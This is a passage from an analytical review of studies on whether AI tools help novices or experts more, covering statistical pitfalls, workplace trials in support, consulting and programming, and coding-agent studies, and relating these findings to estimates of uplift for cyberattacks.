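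They also recommend dividing the work into segments, so that people who fail one can still attempt the next. This matters for attack chains because if AI gets many weak novices past the first step, the people who reach the second step with AI will be less skilled on average than those who reach it without, and AI may look useless there. Letting everyone start the second step from the same position avoids this problem. Recording partial progress also helps. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, more of the people with chatbots than without completed the step.

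Time limits cause a similar problem for measures of speed. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), five data scientists tried to reproduce published research results, sometimes with an AI agent and sometimes without. Sessions without the agent lasted 2.11 times as long, but the true speed-up is probably larger, because 5 of those 25 sessions hit the three-hour limit and none of the 25 sessions with the agent did. If novices hit the time limit more often than experts, a trial will understate novices' speed-up more than experts'.

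Whether novices or experts gain more can also depend on whether gains are measured as differences or ratios. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a gain of 12 percentage points or a ratio of about 3.4. (The paper's headline figure of 4.16 appears to be an odds ratio.) Suppose experts on the same test had gone from 40% to 60%. Their gain would be larger than the novices' in percentage points (20) but smaller as a ratio (1.5).

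Percentage points are the natural unit for predicting how many more attacks will succeed. But researchers often analyze success-or-failure outcomes with logistic regression, whose interaction term compares odds. That term can be negative when δ in percentage points is positive, so researchers should convert the results back into success rates before describing who gained more.

### Groups formed from the results

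Researchers who have no earlier measure of skill sometimes use final scores instead, which can make AI seem to help experts more even when it doesn't. Suppose everyone in a trial is equally skilled and would score 50 without AI, and AI adds 20 points for a random half of the people who get it and nothing for the rest. With AI, the top half score 70 and the bottom half score 50, while everyone in the control group scores 50. Comparing the groups' top and bottom halves suggests that AI gave "experts" 20 points and "novices" nothing, but the "experts" in the AI group are just the people AI happened to help.

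Readers can easily make this mistake when competition reports rank teams by final score. IT Brief, for example, cites figures from the training company Hack The Box in which AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of other teams across the whole field, but only 1.7 times the rate within the top 5%.

Grouping people by how they used the AI is risky for the same reason. Yu and colleagues found that participants who intervened more often in the agent's work tended to score higher (correlation 0.70). Steering the agent may have raised their scores, but success may also have led to more interventions, because people who get further into a network have more decisions to make.

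Quantile effects are easy to confuse with effects by skill. A quantile effect compares the same position in two distributions, such as the 90th percentile of scores with AI and the 90th percentile without it. Suppose a trial has equal numbers of novices and experts, and AI raises novices' scores from 40 to 80 while experts stay at 60. The lower half of scores rises from 40 to 60, and the upper half from 60 to 80. This looks like an equal benefit of 20 points across the distribution, even though only the novices improved.

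The two kinds of effect match only if AI doesn't change how people rank. Quantile effects can still be useful to a defender who worries about how good the best attackers will be and may not care whether they used to be novices. But quantile effects can't show which people AI helped.

### Small groups

Estimating δ takes far more people than estimating an average effect. With two skill groups of equal size, each group's effect is estimated from only half the sample, and the difference between the two estimates is more uncertain than either one. Its margin of error is twice as large as that of the overall effect. Detecting a δ as big as the overall effect therefore takes about four times as many people, and detecting a δ half that size takes sixteen times as many. Few trials are close to that large. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026)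 lists biology studies with 8, 10, 57 and 100 participants, and the RAND trial described by Aguirre and colleagues had 157 and still found no statistically significant uplift overall.

Partial pooling makes better use of small groups by combining each group's own result with the average across groups. If m is the overall average effect and g is one group's estimate, the pooled estimate is

m + w(g − m), where w = v / (v + e²)

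Here v is the variance of the true effects across groups and e is the standard error of the group's estimate. The weight w is close to 1 for a precise estimate and close to 0 for a noisy one.

Suppose the average effect is 12 points and v is 36, meaning that true effects typically differ from the average by about 6 points. A handful of novices show a gain of 40 points with a standard error of 12, so their weight is 0.2 and their pooled estimate is about 18. A larger group shows a gain of 18 points with a standard error of 3, so its weight is 0.8 and its pooled estimate is about 17. The novices' 40-point result is therefore little evidence that they gained more than the larger group. An analysis of Yu and colleagues' study by experience level would need pooling, because the study had only one pair of participants in the lowest category and three in the highest.

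After seeing how few people had completed each task, Hong and colleagues combined the five tasks using partial pooling. Their model let the effect of chatbots vary between tasks but pulled the estimates toward each other, and it accounted for differences in participants' skill. They estimated that chatbots multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Pooling the skill groups' estimates towards a single average treats the groups as interchangeable. If AI helps novices most, the estimate for the smallest novice group may then fall well below its true gain. It is better to pool the estimates towards the line β + δs, so that each moves towards the effect expected at its group's skill level.

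## Workplace experiments with AI assistants in support, consulting and coding

Some of the largest studies of who gains from AI were done in ordinary workplaces, where employers record how well people work and can give an AI tool to some staff before others. In customer support, consulting and programming, weaker performers usually gained more, although some of this evidence is less solid than it first appears. Among small business owners in Kenya, stronger performers gained more. The tools date from 2020 to early 2024, and all were assistants that offered text, code or advice for a person to use.

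### Customer support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed 5,172 people who answered technical questions by online chat for a large business software company. Most worked in the Philippines and helped small American firms with problems that took about 40 minutes each. The AI assistant in the study ran on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. It suggested replies and linked to relevant company documents, and workers could use, edit or ignore its suggestions.

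The company introduced the assistant mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. Because the company could train only a few people at a time, colleagues on the same team got access in different months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared changes in output between people who had gained access and people who hadn't. Access raised the number of problems resolved per hour by 15%, from about 2.0 to 2.3.

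This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because managers chose who got the assistant and tended to pick people who were already more productive. Comparing each person's output with their own earlier output removes the effect of lasting differences in productivity between people. The company also ran a randomised pilot with about 50 people, but the researchers had no data on its control group.

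The study measured workers' skill before they got the AI assistant, by averaging their ranks on speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction over three months. The least skilled fifth resolved 0.5 more problems per hour with AI, a gain of 36%. The most skilled fifth showed no significant change in output, and their resolution rate and customer satisfaction fell slightly. AI therefore narrowed the skill gap in this study, whether we measure the gain in problems per hour or as a percentage. Gains also fell with experience, from 0.7 problems per hour for workers in their first month to nothing for those with more than a year in the job. Newcomers who had used the assistant for two months did as well as workers with over six months' experience and no AI.

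A ceiling effect is an unlikely explanation, since problems resolved per hour have no fixed limit. Regression to the mean is harder to rule out. Averaging scores over three months reduces it, and output rose after access even among the top third of workers, whereas regression to the mean would have lowered their output. Comparing workers with people who had the same earlier scores but no AI would have been a stronger check.

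Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant spread the habits of the best workers. Its developer had given extra weight to top performers' chats when training it. After workers got access, the similarity between low-skilled and high-skilled workers' writing rose from 0.55 to 0.61, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. A high-skilled worker's own writing before and after access scored 0.67. The low-skilled workers changed their writing more. But workers who paste in suggestions from the same system will write more alike even if those suggestions don't reflect the best workers' habits.

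System failures provide better evidence of learning. When the assistant stopped working, people who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. Those who had followed its suggestions closely from the start showed this gain, but those who had often ignored them did not. The estimates are noisy because failures were rare, but they suggest that some people had learned from the assistant.

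If the assistant mainly passed on top performers' methods, the top performers had little to learn from it. Its benefit also depended on how common the problem was. It shortened chats about moderately rare problems by 14%, compared with about 10% for the most routine problems, which even new staff could handle, and 11% for the rarest, where the system had few examples to learn from.

A more recent trial, *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), studied 5,940 support workers at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, all with less than a year in the job. For four weeks in early 2024, about half of them, chosen at random, had an assistant built on Alibaba's Qwen models, which suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. On average, workers with the assistant identified problems 7.9% faster, and their customer ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale.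 Their customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days.

The small average gain in ratings hid large differences by skill, which Ni and colleagues measured by customer ratings in the four weeks before the trial:

| Fifth of workers, by earlier ratings | Effect on time to identify the problem | Effect on customer rating |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −6.4% | +0.81 |
| Second | −10.4% | +0.19 |
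| Middle | −10.9% | +0.08 |
| Fourth | −7.1% | No clear effect |
| Highest | −3.9% | −0.28 |

Ni and colleagues suggest that the assistant disrupted the best workers' routine. Support staff at Alibaba handle several chats at once, and top performers who used the assistant spent longer in other chats before returning to each customer. Their customers waited longer for replies and were more likely to come back within ten minutes.

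The size of these differences is doubtful, however. Among people with AI, the lowest fifth's average rating rose by 0.80, almost exactly the estimated effect, which implies that similar people without AI hardly improved. The highest fifth's average rating fell by 0.16 with AI, but the estimated effect is −0.28, which implies that similar people without AI improved. Even without AI, ratings should have risen in the lowest fifth and fallen in the highest through regression to the mean, because some people were in those groups after an unusually bad or good month. The averages and the estimates may weight people differently, so this isn't conclusive, but the true effects at both ends may well be smaller.

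The levelling also didn't extend to whether problems stayed solved. Repeat contacts didn't change significantly for the lower four fifths of staff, and rose by about one percentage point for the highest fifth. Ni and colleagues point out that company rules limit which solutions staff can offer, so better suggestions may improve the conversation without changing the outcome, and hacking trials usually score only outcomes.

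### Management consulting

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment with 758 staff of Boston Consulting Group, a firm that hires about 1% of applicants. Everyone first completed a task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned people to continue without AI, to use the April 2023 version of GPT-4, or to use it after a short lesson in prompting.

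About half of the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 small tasks, such as dividing up the market and drafting a press release. These tasks had no single right answer, so graders scored the work from 1 to 10. The average score was 4.4 without AI, 5.7 with GPT-4, and 5.9 with GPT-4 and the lesson. Consultants with AI also completed 12% more of the tasks and worked about 25% faster.

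To see who gained most, Dell'Acqua and colleagues split the AI users into halves by their scores on the first task. Both halves did better on the shoe tasks than on that one, and the lower half improved more. This is often taken as evidence that AI narrows skill gaps even among elite professionals. Top performers had room to improve, since the average score with AI was far below 10.

But the comparison includes only people who had AI, so it can't separate the effect of AI from regression to the mean. That regression was probably large, because across all three conditions, people who scored one point higher on the first task scored only about 0.17 points higher on the shoe tasks that followed. The two halves would therefore have moved closer together even if AI had helped everyone equally. A better test would compare how much the gap narrowed with AI to how much it narrowed in the control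 group, which did both tasks without AI.

Scores also varied more among people with AI (standard deviations of 0.61 with GPT-4 and 0.52 with GPT-4 plus the lesson) than among people without it (0.45), so AI didn't make the quality of their work more uniform. It may still have helped the weaker half more if it changed how people ranked.

The other half of the consultants had to advise a company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. This task had a correct answer, and the researchers designed it so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without careful guidance. The spreadsheet seemed complete, but interview notes held details that changed the conclusion. Without AI, 84% of consultants chose the right brand, compared with 71% of those with GPT-4 alone and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the lesson.

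The difference between the two AI groups may be due to chance (p = 0.08), but the results show no sign that the lesson in prompting protected anyone. Graders who didn't know the correct answer found the AI users' recommendations more coherent and persuasive, even when the recommendations were wrong. Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary between the two kinds of task a "jagged technological frontier", because tasks that seem equally hard to people can fall on either side of it.

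Across all three groups, consultants who had got their first task right were about 11 percentage points more likely to choose the right brand. But Dell'Acqua and colleagues didn't report this difference separately for people with AI, so we can't tell from the brand task whether skill protects people from bad AI advice. The task does show that capable people can accept a convincing wrong answer in their own field. A current model might solve this case easily, since each new model can move tasks across the frontier, but people would then meet the same difficulty on harder tasks.

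Dell'Acqua and colleagues also cite a study by Choi and Schwarcz in which AI greatly helped the weakest law students in exams, while stronger students did worse with it. Law exams, like the shoe tasks, are graded on written work, so fluent AI text may earn credit directly.

### Programming at three companies

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed randomised experiments with 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The companies ran the experiments between September 2022 and December 2023 to decide whether to adopt GitHub Copilot, which was then an autocompletion tool that suggested the next lines of code as a developer typed.

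The main outcome was the number of pull requests, which are code changes submitted for review. Using Copilot increased that number by an estimated 26%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%. Output varied greatly from week to week, and many developers didn't try the tool. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks, and the share rose above 40% only after reminders five months later.

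Only Microsoft supplied information about skill. Cui and colleagues divided its developers by time at the company, job level and number of earlier pull requests. They then estimated how being offered Copilot affected pull requests, and how using it affected them among developers who took it up because of the offer.

| Microsoft developers | Effect of using Copilot | Effect of being offered Copilot |
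|---|---|---|
| Shorter time at the company | +39% | +15% |
| Longer time at the company | +13% | −5% |
| Junior | +40% | +13% |
| Senior | +7% | −8% |
| Lower earlier output | +33% | +11% |
| Higher earlier output | +24% | −3% |

The less skilled or less experienced group gained more in every comparison. All three differences in the effect of being offered an AI assistant were statistically significant at about the 1% level, but none of the differences in the effect of using one was significant, with p-values from 0.13 to 0.65.

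The effect of the offer partly reflects who chose to try the tool. By the end of the study, 82% of newer developers had tried Copilot, compared with 72% of those with longer tenure. Lower uptake can't fully explain the difference, because it would shrink a group's gain towards zero but wouldn't turn it into a loss. The negative figures may be noise, or experienced developers' output may have followed a different trend for reasons unrelated to AI. The finding that less experienced developers gained more is therefore plausible but unproven.

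Job level is also a flawed measure of skill. The earliest data on it date from March 2023, six months after the experiment began, so a developer whom Copilot had helped to a promotion could have been placed in the senior group. Hire dates and earlier output avoid this problem because they come from before the experiment. Pull requests have no upper limit, so even the best developers had room to submit more, but senior staff often spend less of their time coding, and AI might help them in ways that a count of pull requests doesn't measure.

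Results on code quality were mixed. At Microsoft, reviewers approved a larger share of code changes after developers adopted Copilot. At Accenture, the success rate for compiling code (turning it into a program the computer can run) fell by 17%. These experiments tested autocompletion, but developers can now hand whole tasks to agents, so the results may be a poor guide to how skill matters in programming today.

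### Business owners in Kenya

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that stronger performers can gain more from AI. The five-month experiment randomly gave some of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs access to a GPT-4 business assistant. On average, access had no detectable effect on revenue or profit.

The average combined two opposite results. In the published version of the study, Otis and colleagues estimate that AI made entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing badly perform nearly 10% worse, while those who had been doing well may have gained over 15%. The researchers are more confident that AI's effect differed between the two groups than they are about the size of the strong performers' gain. They measured initial performance before anyone got access to the AI, and businesses have plenty of room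 to grow. Regression to the mean can't easily explain the result, because it would make weak performers appear to gain.

The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice. The difference seems to come from which advice they followed. Suppose the assistant tells a shopkeeper to lower prices, advertise more and stock a new product. Each suggestion sounds sensible, but lower prices could ruin a shop with thin margins. The assistant can't choose well among these suggestions unless the shopkeeper tells it what matters, and a struggling shopkeeper may not know.

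In the model by Huang and colleagues, someone working alone is never worse off for having AI because they can decline to use it. That is true only if people know when AI will do worse than they would. The weaker entrepreneurs apparently didn't know, and they couldn't find out quickly, because a business decision may take months to show results and other things will have changed by then.

A November 2024 paper by the economics student Aidan Toner-Rodgers, about scientists using AI to discover new materials, was once another leading example of AI helping experts most. In *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), MIT said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. Its results are therefore not evidence about AI and skill, though older articles still cite them.

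### How hacking compares with these jobs

Hacking has several of the features that seem to make AI more helpful to weaker performers in support and programming. Much of it consists of diagnosing a technical problem from its symptoms, and an AI can learn from a large body of writing on it, including published solutions to old CTF challenges. Results are often easy to test, so a novice can try a suggestion, see that it fails and ask for another without understanding why it failed. The consultants with the brand problem couldn't do that because they got no feedback on whether they had found the correct answer.

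In other ways hacking is more like running a business, because someone looking for a way into a system usually has several plausible leads and has to decide which to pursue. If an AI gives a novice and an expert the same list, the expert may pick the promising lead while the novice pursues a hopeless one. In a CTF, this mistake only wastes time, and the novice may discover it within hours, but in a real intrusion it can alert the defenders and end the attempt.

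Almost everyone in the support, consulting and programming studies could already do the job. Even the least skilled fifth of support workers in the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues resolved about 1.4 problems per hour before they had AI, and the weaker consultants had passed a highly selective hiring process. These workers are more like junior security staff than like someone who has never tried to break into a system. A beginner who would fail completely without AI has more room to improve, but may lack the knowledge to benefit from an assistant at all.

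The studies also mostly measured how much familiar work people completed. This is closer to what Rodriguez and colleagues, writing about cyberattacks, call throughput uplift than to capability uplift. A support worker who resolves a third more problems is more productive, but hacking trials often test whether people can solve a problem they couldn't solve otherwise. AI could increase throughput most for novices and capability most for experts.

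Attack chains make this difference larger because one failed step can end an attack, whereas a support worker who fails to resolve one chat can still succeed at the next. The invented novices from the five-step attack complete each step 30% of the time without AI. If AI raised that rate by 36%, the gain seen among the least skilled support workers, they would complete each step 41% of the time. Their chance of completing the whole attack would rise from 0.2% to only about 1%. AI can therefore greatly narrow the skill gap on single steps and still leave novices almost certain to fail overall.

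Hackers also face defenders who hide information and change their systems, whereas customers want the support worker to succeed and will answer questions. The support assistant that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied was trained on thousands of conversations about the same company's products, with records of which ones had gone well. An attacker rarely has comparable data for a particular target.

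The top support workers gained little from an assistant that had learned largely from people like them. Current hacking agents may help skilled people more, because they can solve the harder RAND challenges, which technically trained people found very difficult.

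## Studies of programmers who direct coding agents

The Copilot experiments at Microsoft and Accenture tested autocompletion. A coding agent, such as Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or the one in the Cursor editor, takes a description of a change, edits the files, runs the program and tries again if something breaks. The developer mostly gives instructions and reviews results, much like someone directing a hacking agent. On a small, well-specified task, weaker programmers can do as well as stronger ones when both use agents. In everyday work, people who know more about the task seem to get better results from agents. But most of the evidence for this compares agent users with each other, so it doesn't measure uplift.

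### Students building a small game

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether levelling persists when programmers delegate work to an agent. In the study, 54 computer science students took a 12-question quiz on web programming, then had up to 50 minutes to build a web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe. Each student was randomly given either an agent that edited their files or a chatbot that offered only generic snippets of five lines or fewer. Both tools ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

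Among students with the chatbot, those with higher quiz scores built more accurate games, but quiz scores made no clear difference among students with the agent, because nearly all of them did well. The agent levelled the results, though this may partly be a ceiling effect, since a harder game might have separated the students again. The "novices" were computer science students, in a group that averaged five years of coding. The comparison group had a weak chatbot, so the experiment measures what an agent adds to limited help rather than to no help.

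In the five-step attack model, this is the case where the agent's success rate is close to 1, so the operator's ability to rescue it hardly matters. That ability would matter if the agent got stuck, and the students who used the agent were poorly prepared to rescue it. When Balepur and colleagues asked students about their own code, the agent users scored more than 0.8 standard deviations below the chatbot users. In both groups, students with higher quiz scores understood their code better.

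Everyone then had to add features to their game with only the restricted chatbot. Former agent users did slightly better, apparently because they started from a better game. They did worse than the others once the researchers adjusted for the accuracy of the first version, but that adjustment is hard to interpret because the agent affected the first version. Someone who built a perfect game with the chatbot is probably a stronger programmer than someone who built one with the agent, and a 12-question quiz measures only part of that difference.

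### Who accepts an agent's code

Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied tens of thousands of Cursor users. *The productivity impact of coding agents*, a summary by Schulz published by Cursor, reports that companies merged 39% more pull requests after the agent became the editor's default mode. According to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, that figure comes from comparing 24 organisations that already had Cursor with eight that didn't. The share of merged changes that developers later reversed did not change significantly. Eight organisations is a small comparison group. The 39% is also an average for whole organisations, so we can't tell from it whether junior or senior developers gained more.

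Developers with 6.6 more years of experience (one standard deviation) accepted the agent's edits at a rate about 6% higher. This difference is relative, so if the average developer accepted 50% of edits, the more experienced one would accept 53%. With Cursor's autocompletion, junior developers accepted more. Experienced developers were also more likely to plan before asking for code, by 1.6 percentage points per standard deviation of experience, and people who planned first accepted more of the agent's edits.

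Acceptance rates don't show that agents reverse the levelling found with autocompletion, because accepting an edit isn't the same as benefiting from it. A developer who accepts nine edits out of ten may have been able to write them all just as quickly, while one who rejects half may still save a day. Careless people can also accept a lot of code. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership reports that designers accepted the agent's code 14% more often than engineers did, and it seems unlikely that designers are the better judges of code.

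Schulz suggests several reasons for the experience gap. Experienced developers may give the agent better context, which would be a real advantage because it would improve the agent's work. They may also be more confident in judging its output, or give it narrower tasks that are easier to get right. If the gap comes only from choosing easier tasks, a trial that gave everyone the same task might not find one.

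### Larger percentage gains for less active developers

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared autocompletion with interactive agents, which a developer supervises in real time, and autonomous agents, which work on a task alone and return a finished pull request. They matched each person who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, because a developer from the same period might have used AI without leaving a trace.

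The main outcome was the number of commits, which are saved bundles of related code changes. After about five months, autocompletion had raised commits by 36% and interactive agents by 109%. Autonomous agents made their own commits, equal to another 34% of the developer's earlier output. People may adopt new tools when they get busier, so the researchers ran the same analysis on Docker, a popular programming tool without AI. Commits showed a lasting rise of 23% after developers adopted Docker, which suggests that busy periods explain only a small part of the gain from interactive agents.

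The gains varied greatly with how active people had been before they adopted the tool:

| Developers, by earlier commits | Autocompletion | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least active quarter | +85% | +217% | +105% |
| Second quarter | +26% | +113% | +35% |
| Third quarter | +21% | +79% | +17% |
| Most active quarter | +21% | +62% | +7% |

Less active developers gained more from every tool in percentage terms, but not in number of commits. Among those who adopted interactive agents, the least active quarter had been making about 0.4 commits a week, so their 217% increase is roughly one extra commit a week. The most active quarter had been making about 21, so their 62% increase is roughly 13 extra. These conversions are approximate because the percentages are averages of individual developers' increases, but the difference is too large for this to change the result.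 The same agents therefore appear to narrow the gap between novices and experts when gains are measured in percentages, and to widen it when they are measured in commits.

Earlier activity is also a poor measure of skill. The study counts only work in public projects, so a senior engineer who writes code full-time for a bank may appear among the least active developers.

A comparison between products hints at an effect of skill in the other direction, with more skilled programmers gaining more. Commits rose by 199% among people who adopted Claude Code and by 43% among those who adopted GitHub's interactive agent. Demirer and colleagues suggest that Claude Code, which people mostly run from a command line, may attract more sophisticated programmers who would benefit more from any tool. But Claude Code may also have been the better agent, and their method can't separate the two explanations.

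### More code, but not much more software

Much of the extra code never became finished software. Interactive agents raised the number of lines changed by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases (versions packaged for people to use) by only 20%. All the tools together raised commits by 180% and releases by 30%. More new apps also appeared in app stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase.

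Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which code passes through a series of stages, each of which also needs human effort. If the amount of work arriving at a stage is multiplied by A, and the human effort there stays fixed, the stage's output is multiplied by

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is how strongly the stage's output depends on incoming work, and σ is how easily incoming work can replace human effort. The researchers estimate that σ is about 0.25, so ρ is −3. If θ is 0.5, doubling the amount of code raises the stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited amount raises it by only 26%. People can't review and combine code any faster than before, so most of the extra code waits.

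Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found the same kind of bottleneck inside companies. Using records from 718 firms, they estimate that adopting agents raised pull requests by 23%. Completed work didn't rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent a larger share of changes back for revision.

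If checking limits output, people who check quickly and well should gain more from agents, as Huang and colleagues' model of verification predicts. These two studies don't test that prediction, because they measure the bottleneck without comparing better and worse reviewers. The bottleneck may also be smaller in hacking, because an attacker may need a program to work only once, while company programmers have to get their code approved by colleagues and maintain it for years. But an attacker still has to get past the hardest step in the attack chain.

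### METR's trials with experienced developers

The best-known evidence against large gains for experts comes from METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems. In early 2025 it ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. According to the trial's abstract, quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, they completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each task, and those who could use it usually used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers had expected it to make them faster.

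This result can't show that AI helps novices and hinders experts, though people often cite it as evidence of that, because the trial included only experts. It estimates AI's effect at one level of skill, so it can't be used to estimate δ, the change in that effect as skill rises. Novices might have become much faster on the same tasks, or they might have slowed down even more than the experts did. Comparing METR's developers with the junior staff in the Copilot experiments doesn't give an estimate of δ either, since the tools, tasks and measures were all different.

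METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer AI tools and more developers. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, announced that its results were unreliable. The trial had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time per task for both groups, although neither estimate is statistically significant:

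| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025 | 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025 | 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The returning developers appear to have gained more than the new ones, but the gap is only about as large as its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The comparison also doesn't cleanly isolate skill, because the new developers came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones.

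The bigger problem was that some developers and tasks were missing from the trial. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Some participants also didn't finish tasks after learning they couldn't use AI. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, which made their time hard to measure.

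METR concludes that AI probably saved more time than the estimates suggest, and that the trial was likely missing the most active adopters of AI. People who are unusually good at directing agents lose the most by working without them. If they decline to take part, a trial can miss a pattern in which AI helps experts more, even when it recruits people at every level of experience.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a blogger who writes as TFD uses METR's published data to look for variation within the second trial. TFD estimates a speed-up of 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had predicted, before the random assignment, that AI would save them at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. If that difference is real, developers have some idea of which tasks are worth handing over to AI, and that knowledge may be part of what a skilled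 operator contributes. But TFD tried several cut-offs, picked one that gave a large difference, and reports no margins of error.

TFD also estimated a separate effect for each developer, using a form of partial pooling. The largest speed-up was 25%. The highest of 57 noisy estimates is usually partly luck, although pooling reduces this. The analysis doesn't relate the differences to skill, so we can't tell how experienced the developer who gained most was compared with the others. To allow roughly for the missing people and tasks, TFD assumed that they made up half the total and would have shown gains near the top of the observed range. This raised the overall speed-up to about 20%, which TFD intended as a deliberately high estimate.

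Studies can avoid the refusals by letting everyone use AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, participants had eight hours of active working time to make the same AI training script run faster. The researchers randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This measures the benefit of having a better agent rather than of having one at all. With enough participants at different skill levels, the same design could show who gains most when agents improve.

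### Success by knowledge of the task

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), the largest study of agent users' expertise, covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Another Claude model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at that specific task on a five-point scale. An accountant who has never used Python would count as an expert if they told Claude exactly which accounting rules a script must enforce and caught the case it got wrong. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar language would count as a beginner.

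A session counted as a verified success if the model judged that the user had achieved their goal and the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests. Novices achieved verified success in 15% of sessions, and people rated intermediate or higher did so in 28% to 33%. These figures adjust for the type of work, its estimated value and several other differences. The largest improvement was from novice to intermediate. If the same pattern holds for hacking agents, working knowledge of security would give operators most of the benefit of deep expertise.

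Knowing how to code mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had verified successes 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Anthropic concludes that a coding background matters less when people use agents, but that knowledge of the problem still helps. A hacker's problem is usually one of computer security, so a lawyer or accountant who succeeds with Claude Code couldn't necessarily direct an attack equally well.

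The expertise ratings come from the same transcripts as the judgements of success, and are based partly on whether the user corrects Claude or Claude corrects the user. A user who struggles because a session is going badly for some other reason may therefore look less expert. People with software experience may also be more likely to run tests and save their work, which would leave more evidence of success. That difference in evidence can't easily explain the whole gap, because a looser measure that doesn't require such evidence shows a similar gap. By that measure, 77% of novice sessions were at least partly successful, compared with 91% or 92% for people rated intermediate or higher.

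Even if the ratings are accurate, the study can't show who gained most from the agent, because it doesn't include people working without one. Suppose novices would have succeeded 2% of the time without Claude Code and experts 25% of the time. Novices would then have gained 13 percentage points and experts fewer than 10, even though experts succeeded about twice as often with it. If the experts' rate without an agent had instead been 10%, they would have gained more than the novices.

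### Direction and checking

In the typical session that Anthropic studied, the user made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Each instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions by Claude, compared with five for a novice. Much of this gap reflects other differences between the users and their tasks. After adjusting for those, each step up the five-point expertise scale is associated with 9% more actions, or about 41% more from bottom to top, compared with 140% before the adjustment.

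The value of expertise was clearest in sessions that ran into trouble, such as errors or repeated failed attempts. Experts still reached a verified success in 15% of these sessions, compared with 4% for novices. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of them, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. This fits the idea that skilled operators recover from failed steps, although the same doubts about the ratings apply.

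People often supervise coding agents closely. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with these agents, the most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps to a stable goal and meticulously corrects the agent's output. Even in "vibe coding" sessions, where people leave most of the coding to the agent, 37% behaved this way. The label describes behavior, so it doesn't establish that these users were experts.

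*Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) found that developers who worked actively with an agent and built on its output were more successful than those who didn't. As with the penetration testers studied by Yu and colleagues, success may have led to the involvement instead of the other way round.

People may also need practice with agents, whatever they know about the task. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), professional robotics developers tried an agent on two days. On all but one of the tasks, their results were worse than results without AI on at least one of the days. According to the study, their inexperience with agents was a major factor. By the second day, the gap had narrowed for code quality and readability but mostly remained for whether the code did its job. In *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025), by contrast, developers who knew Copilot but were new to agents became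 more productive, though they wanted to understand better what the agent had done.

Better models may matter more than practice. Demirer and colleagues tracked people who adopted Claude Code in the first three weeks after its release. Their gains levelled off for months, then rose sharply when Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5. Steady learning would have produced a more gradual rise.

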